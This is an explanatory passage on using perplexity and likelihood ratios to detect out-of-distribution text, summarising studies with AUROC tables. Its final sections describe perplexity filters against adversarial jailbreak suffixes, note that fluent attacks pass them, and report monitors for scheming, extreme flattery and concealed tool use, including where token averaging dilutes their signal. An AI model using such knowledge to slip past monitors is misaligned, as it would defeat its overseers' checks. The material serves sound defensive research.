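Arora, Huang and He (2021) show in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* why averaging over tokens matters. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 on IMDB film reviews, which are about a paragraph long, and used SST-2 film reviews, which are one or two sentences long, as outliers. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.969, but the total log-likelihood had an AUROC near 0 because the short reviews almost always had the higher total.

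Averaging can hide a short strange passage in a long ordinary text. This can happen even if ordinary tokens have a log-probability of −3 nats and strange tokens have a log-probability of −8.5 nats, which is a probability of about 1/5,000.

| Text | Total, in nats | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ordinary tokens | −30 | 20 |
| 10 ordinary, then 20 strange | −200 | 795 |
| 300 ordinary, then 20 strange | −1,070 | 28 |
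| 10 strange tokens | −85 | 5,000 |

The same 20 strange tokens raise the perplexity of a short text about fortyfold but raise a long text's perplexity by less than 50%. A windowed score avoids this dilution by computing the perplexity of each short stretch of text and using the highest value. With ten-token windows, both mixed texts in the table score 5,000.

However, windows make false alarms more likely in long texts. If each ordinary window independently has a 0.1% chance of exceeding the threshold, a text of 3,000 tokens has a 26% chance of a false alarm.

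Perplexity depends on context as well as length. *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) describes a cyberattack detector that computes the perplexity of each system log entry given earlier entries. An entry that is normal in itself can score high because it follows unusual events.

### Repetitive text

Repetitive text is the closest textual counterpart to the constant images to which density models assign such high likelihood. *DharmaOCR* (2026) describes how the probability of a repeated phrase grows with each occurrence, which can trap a model in a loop. Suppose 30 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 are followed by five copies of a four-token phrase. If the loss is 4 nats per token on the first copy and 0.2 on the others, the perplexity of the whole text is about 9.

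Arora and colleagues saw this effect in a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs for testing whether the second sentence follows from the first. When they added five copies of "and true is true" to the first sentence of each pair, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.196. The AUROC was 0.045 for pairs whose two sentences were nearly identical except for a word and its opposite. They attribute both failures to the high likelihood that language models assign to repetition, which Holtzman and colleagues had described in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020). Adding the phrase just once, to the second sentence, gave an AUROC of 0.424, which Arora and colleagues attribute to the change being too small to detect.

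Language models repeat words more often than ordinary text does. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), a model's predicted next token had already appeared in the preceding 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the actual next token.

Perplexity can also be inverted as an outlier score when the outliers are machine-written text. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) found that GPT-2 and similar models give machine-written text lower perplexity than human text. If human writing is the normal data, the usual rule that high perplexity marks an outlier would rank machine-written text as more normal than human text, so a detector has to look for low perplexity instead.

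### Changes of style and changes of topic

Whether perplexity detects outliers better than a classifier's confidence depends on how the outliers differ from normal text. Arora and colleagues distinguish two kinds of change. In a background shift, the features that change are unrelated to the label, as when a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews receives restaurant reviews. In a semantic shift, the features that change are the ones that determine the label, as when a news classifier receives stories on a new topic.

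They compared the perplexity of GPT-2 with the confidence of RoBERTa, a language model of similar size that they fine-tuned as a classifier. The table gives the AUROC for some of their dataset pairs. Yelp contains reviews of businesses, and SNLI and RTE are similar to MNLI.

| Training set | Outliers | Shift | Perplexity | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp | Background | 0.987 | 0.575 |
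| IMDB | Yelp | Background | 0.779 | 0.671 |
| SNLI | MNLI | Background | 0.967 | 0.756 |
| MNLI | RTE | Background | 0.680 | 0.765 |
| Five news topics | 36 other topics | Semantic | 0.602 | 0.789 |
| Four Wikipedia categories | Ten other categories | Semantic | 0.754 | 0.888 |

Perplexity did better than classifier confidence on 11 of the 12 background shifts between data sets, and confidence did better on both semantic shifts. A classifier learns mostly features that help it predict the label, so its confidence may not change when only the background does. Perplexity depends on every word, so variation in the rest of the text can hide a change in the few words that reveal the topic. For example, suppose a new topic raises the average negative log-likelihood of a story by 0.1 nats per token, but the standard deviation among normal stories is 0.4. If both groups have Gaussian scores with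 this spread, the AUROC is only 0.57.

Detecting a background shift is not always useful. The SST-2 classifier was 94.4% accurate on Yelp reviews and 93.8% accurate on its own test set, so its high confidence was justified, and rejecting the Yelp reviews would discard mostly correct predictions. A warning would be more useful for the SNLI classifier, whose accuracy fell from 90.1% to 77.9% on MNLI.

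Neither perplexity nor confidence is reliable when the change to the text is small. When people made minimal edits to IMDB reviews to reverse the opinion, perplexity detected the edited reviews with an AUROC of 0.535, compared with 0.637 for confidence.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

A language model usually starts as a general base model, which developers then fine-tune on narrower data. This provides both parts of a likelihood ratio without further training. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) use the score

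log p_fine-tuned(x) − log p_base(x)

A low score marks an outlier, because fine-tuning has done little to make the text more probable. Schirrmeister and colleagues built their image detector the same way, by fine-tuning a copy of a general Glow model. For text, the base model represents human language in general, so using the score means assuming that outliers are also ordinary language.

The table gives the AUROC of the likelihood alone and of the ratio, both with the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

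| Normal text | Outliers | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | SST-2 film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | IMDB film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Voice commands (SNIPS) | Other types of command | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| User requests (CLINC150) | Out-of-scope requests | 0.821 | 0.917 |
| Enron emails | Spam | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Text messages | Spam | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The first row overstates the advantage of the ratio. The likelihood here is summed over the whole text, and SST-2 reviews are much shorter than newsgroup posts, so the reviews score as more normal just because they are shorter. Perplexity would have been a fairer baseline because it averages over tokens.

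Length also affects the ratio, but in the opposite direction. Suppose fine-tuning on newsgroup posts raised the log-probability of every token by 0.2 nats, even in film reviews. A 300-token post would gain 60 nats and a 20-token review only 4, so the ratio would rank the review as the outlier because it is short. The IMDB result is stronger evidence because IMDB reviews are longer and the ratio still separated them perfectly.

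The likelihood ratio did worse than likelihood on spam text messages. Zhang and colleagues point out that spammers often misspell words on purpose, which violates the assumption that outliers are ordinary language. Both models probably assign such messages low likelihood, so subtracting one log-likelihood from the other removes the signal. Fine-tuning the reference model on spam raised the AUROC to 1.000, but this requires examples of the outliers.

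The ratio also works poorly on short questions. For a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, the ratio computed on the question had an AUROC of 0.214 for general-knowledge questions from the SQuAD data set. Zhang and colleagues therefore let the model answer and scored the answer instead, since a specialised model often responds strangely to unfamiliar questions. When they asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, the mathematics model calculated the percentage of states that have them and concluded, "The answer is: 30".

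The best way to score the answer varied between models. For the mathematics model, the ratio for the answer given the question had an AUROC of 0.739 on SQuAD, compared with 0.638 for the answer alone. For a model fine-tuned on legal text, the AUROCs were 0.392 and 0.908 respectively. Zhang and colleagues prefer the answer alone because its AUROC was above 0.5 in every test, but they could learn this only by testing on known outliers.

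### Perplexity of the output

For models that summarise or translate text, we can also compute the perplexity of the model's output y given the input x. This reflects how much probability the model assigns to its output, much like a classifier's confidence, and not how common the input is.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) tested output perplexity as an outlier score on a summariser fine-tuned on BBC news. The model often summarised CNN articles as "All images are copyrighted". Even so, output perplexity tended to rank articles from CNN and the Daily Mail as more normal than BBC articles, with an AUROC of 0.424.

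An alternative to perplexity is to average the network's internal features over the tokens, then fit one Gaussian to the averages from normal text and another to those from general web text. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the first Gaussian minus the distance to the second, which makes it a likelihood ratio on features.

*AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) retested perplexity and proposed a method that does not weight all tokens equally. In the paper's example, normal texts have one token at (1, 1) and one at (−1, −1), while outliers have one at (1, −1) and one at (−1, 1). Both kinds of text average to (0, 0), so averaging hides the difference, much as it hides a strange passage in a long text. AP-OOD can learn which tokens to emphasise from normal texts alone.

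The table gives the AUROC on four sets of outliers. Both feature-based scores use features of the output.

| Outliers | Perplexity, 2022 | Perplexity, 2026 | Distance ratio | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.417 | 0.958 | 0.935 |
| Other news publishers | 0.665 | 0.529 | 0.962 | 0.944 |
| Reddit posts | 0.909 | 0.826 | 0.998 | 0.987 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.779 | 0.998 | 0.989 |

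The two studies agree that output perplexity is a poor detector of news from other publishers, but their translation results conflict. For an English-to-French model, Ren and colleagues obtained AUROCs of 0.343 on texts about information technology and 0.359 on film subtitles, while Hofmann and colleagues obtained 0.913 on both. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that perplexity works better for translation than for summarisation because a sentence has fewer good translations than an article has good summaries. This difference between the tasks can't explain why the earlier translation results were so much worse. The earlier model had trained for 2 million steps and the later one for 100,000, but neither study shows whether this affected the results.

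Perplexity predicts output quality better when the input is familiar. For BBC articles, its rank correlation with human ratings of the summaries was 0.256, compared with 0.053 for the distance ratio. For casual dialogues, perplexity's correlation dropped to 0.068. Across all the data sets combined, perplexity had a correlation of 0.300, the distance ratio 0.385, and the sum of their percentile ranks 0.415. Ren and colleagues use this combined score to decide when a system should withhold its output.

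### Filtering adversarial prompts

Perplexity can also serve as a security filter. Some automated attacks on chatbots append a string of apparent gibberish to a harmful request to get the model to comply. These strings have very high perplexity.

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of about 1,400 machine-generated attack prompts and 175,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 90% of the attack prompts had a perplexity above 1,000. But some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, particularly short ones that contained code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English.

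The attacks were usually longer than these ordinary prompts because they added a suffix to a complete request. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a small classifier on perplexity and length. In their test results, it detected 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks, and their summary scores imply fewer than 20 false alarms among roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts. Most of these ordinary prompts came from standard data sets, however, and Alon and Kamfonas note that a fuller sample of real conversations would be preferable.

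In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested two perplexity filters on five chatbots, a plain one and one that used windows of ten tokens. They set each threshold just high enough to accept every harmful request without an adversarial suffix. At most 1% of the attacks passed the plain filter, and none passed the windowed one.

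Both filters had a high rate of false alarms. On average, the plain filter flagged 6.3% of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter flagged 8.9%, with the windowed filter's rate ranging from 2.5% to 16% depending on the chatbot. If one prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a filter that flags 8.9% of ordinary prompts raises about 890 false alarms for every attack it catches. Jain and colleagues consider this untenable if the system refuses every flagged prompt, but they suggest that a flag could trigger further checks.

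Attacks written in fluent language generally pass perplexity filters, and Alon and Kamfonas's classifier missed all 23 human-written attacks in its test set. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) similarly reports that, for Google's Gemini 1.5 models, the filter worked extremely well on unreadable attacks but not on readable ones. It also warns of false alarms on code, web addresses and mathematics. However, the filter needs little extra computation, because a model can compute perplexity during normal operation.

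### Monitoring conversations

Perplexity can also supplement a guard model, a classifier that labels conversations as safe or unsafe. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested this on seven kinds of unsafe behaviour they kept out of the guard model's training data. They fine-tuned a language model on safe conversations and added its perplexity, multiplied by a weight, to the guard model's score. They chose the largest weight that did not reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, which required no examples of the new behaviours.

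The table gives the percentage of conversations flagged when the threshold allows false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations. All the monitors use the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, an open model. "Distance" is the Mahalanobis distance on the guard model's features.

| Conversations | Guard model | With perplexity | With distance | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
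| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Concealed use of tools | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Average of seven unsafe sets | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Harmless, in Swahili | 0.0% | 10.9% | 98.4% | 97.8% |

Perplexity helps most when the unusual behaviour runs through the whole response. Flattery, for example, affects many tokens, whereas a false statement about a tool may affect only a few, so averaging over the conversation dilutes its signal. Feng and colleagues averaged over all tokens and did not report a windowed version.

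A guard model with 1.5 billion parameters, combined with the best-performing outlier score, matched or beat a model about 20 times larger that had no outlier score. The best combination in the table still misses more than half of the unsafe conversations on average.

The Swahili conversations are translations of safe ones, so every flag is a false alarm. Perplexity flags about one in nine of them, far fewer than the distance does. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distance reduced its false alarm rate from 98.4% to 7.6% without lowering the average detection rate. Developers can apply this fix only after they notice that a harmless kind of conversation is causing false alarms.
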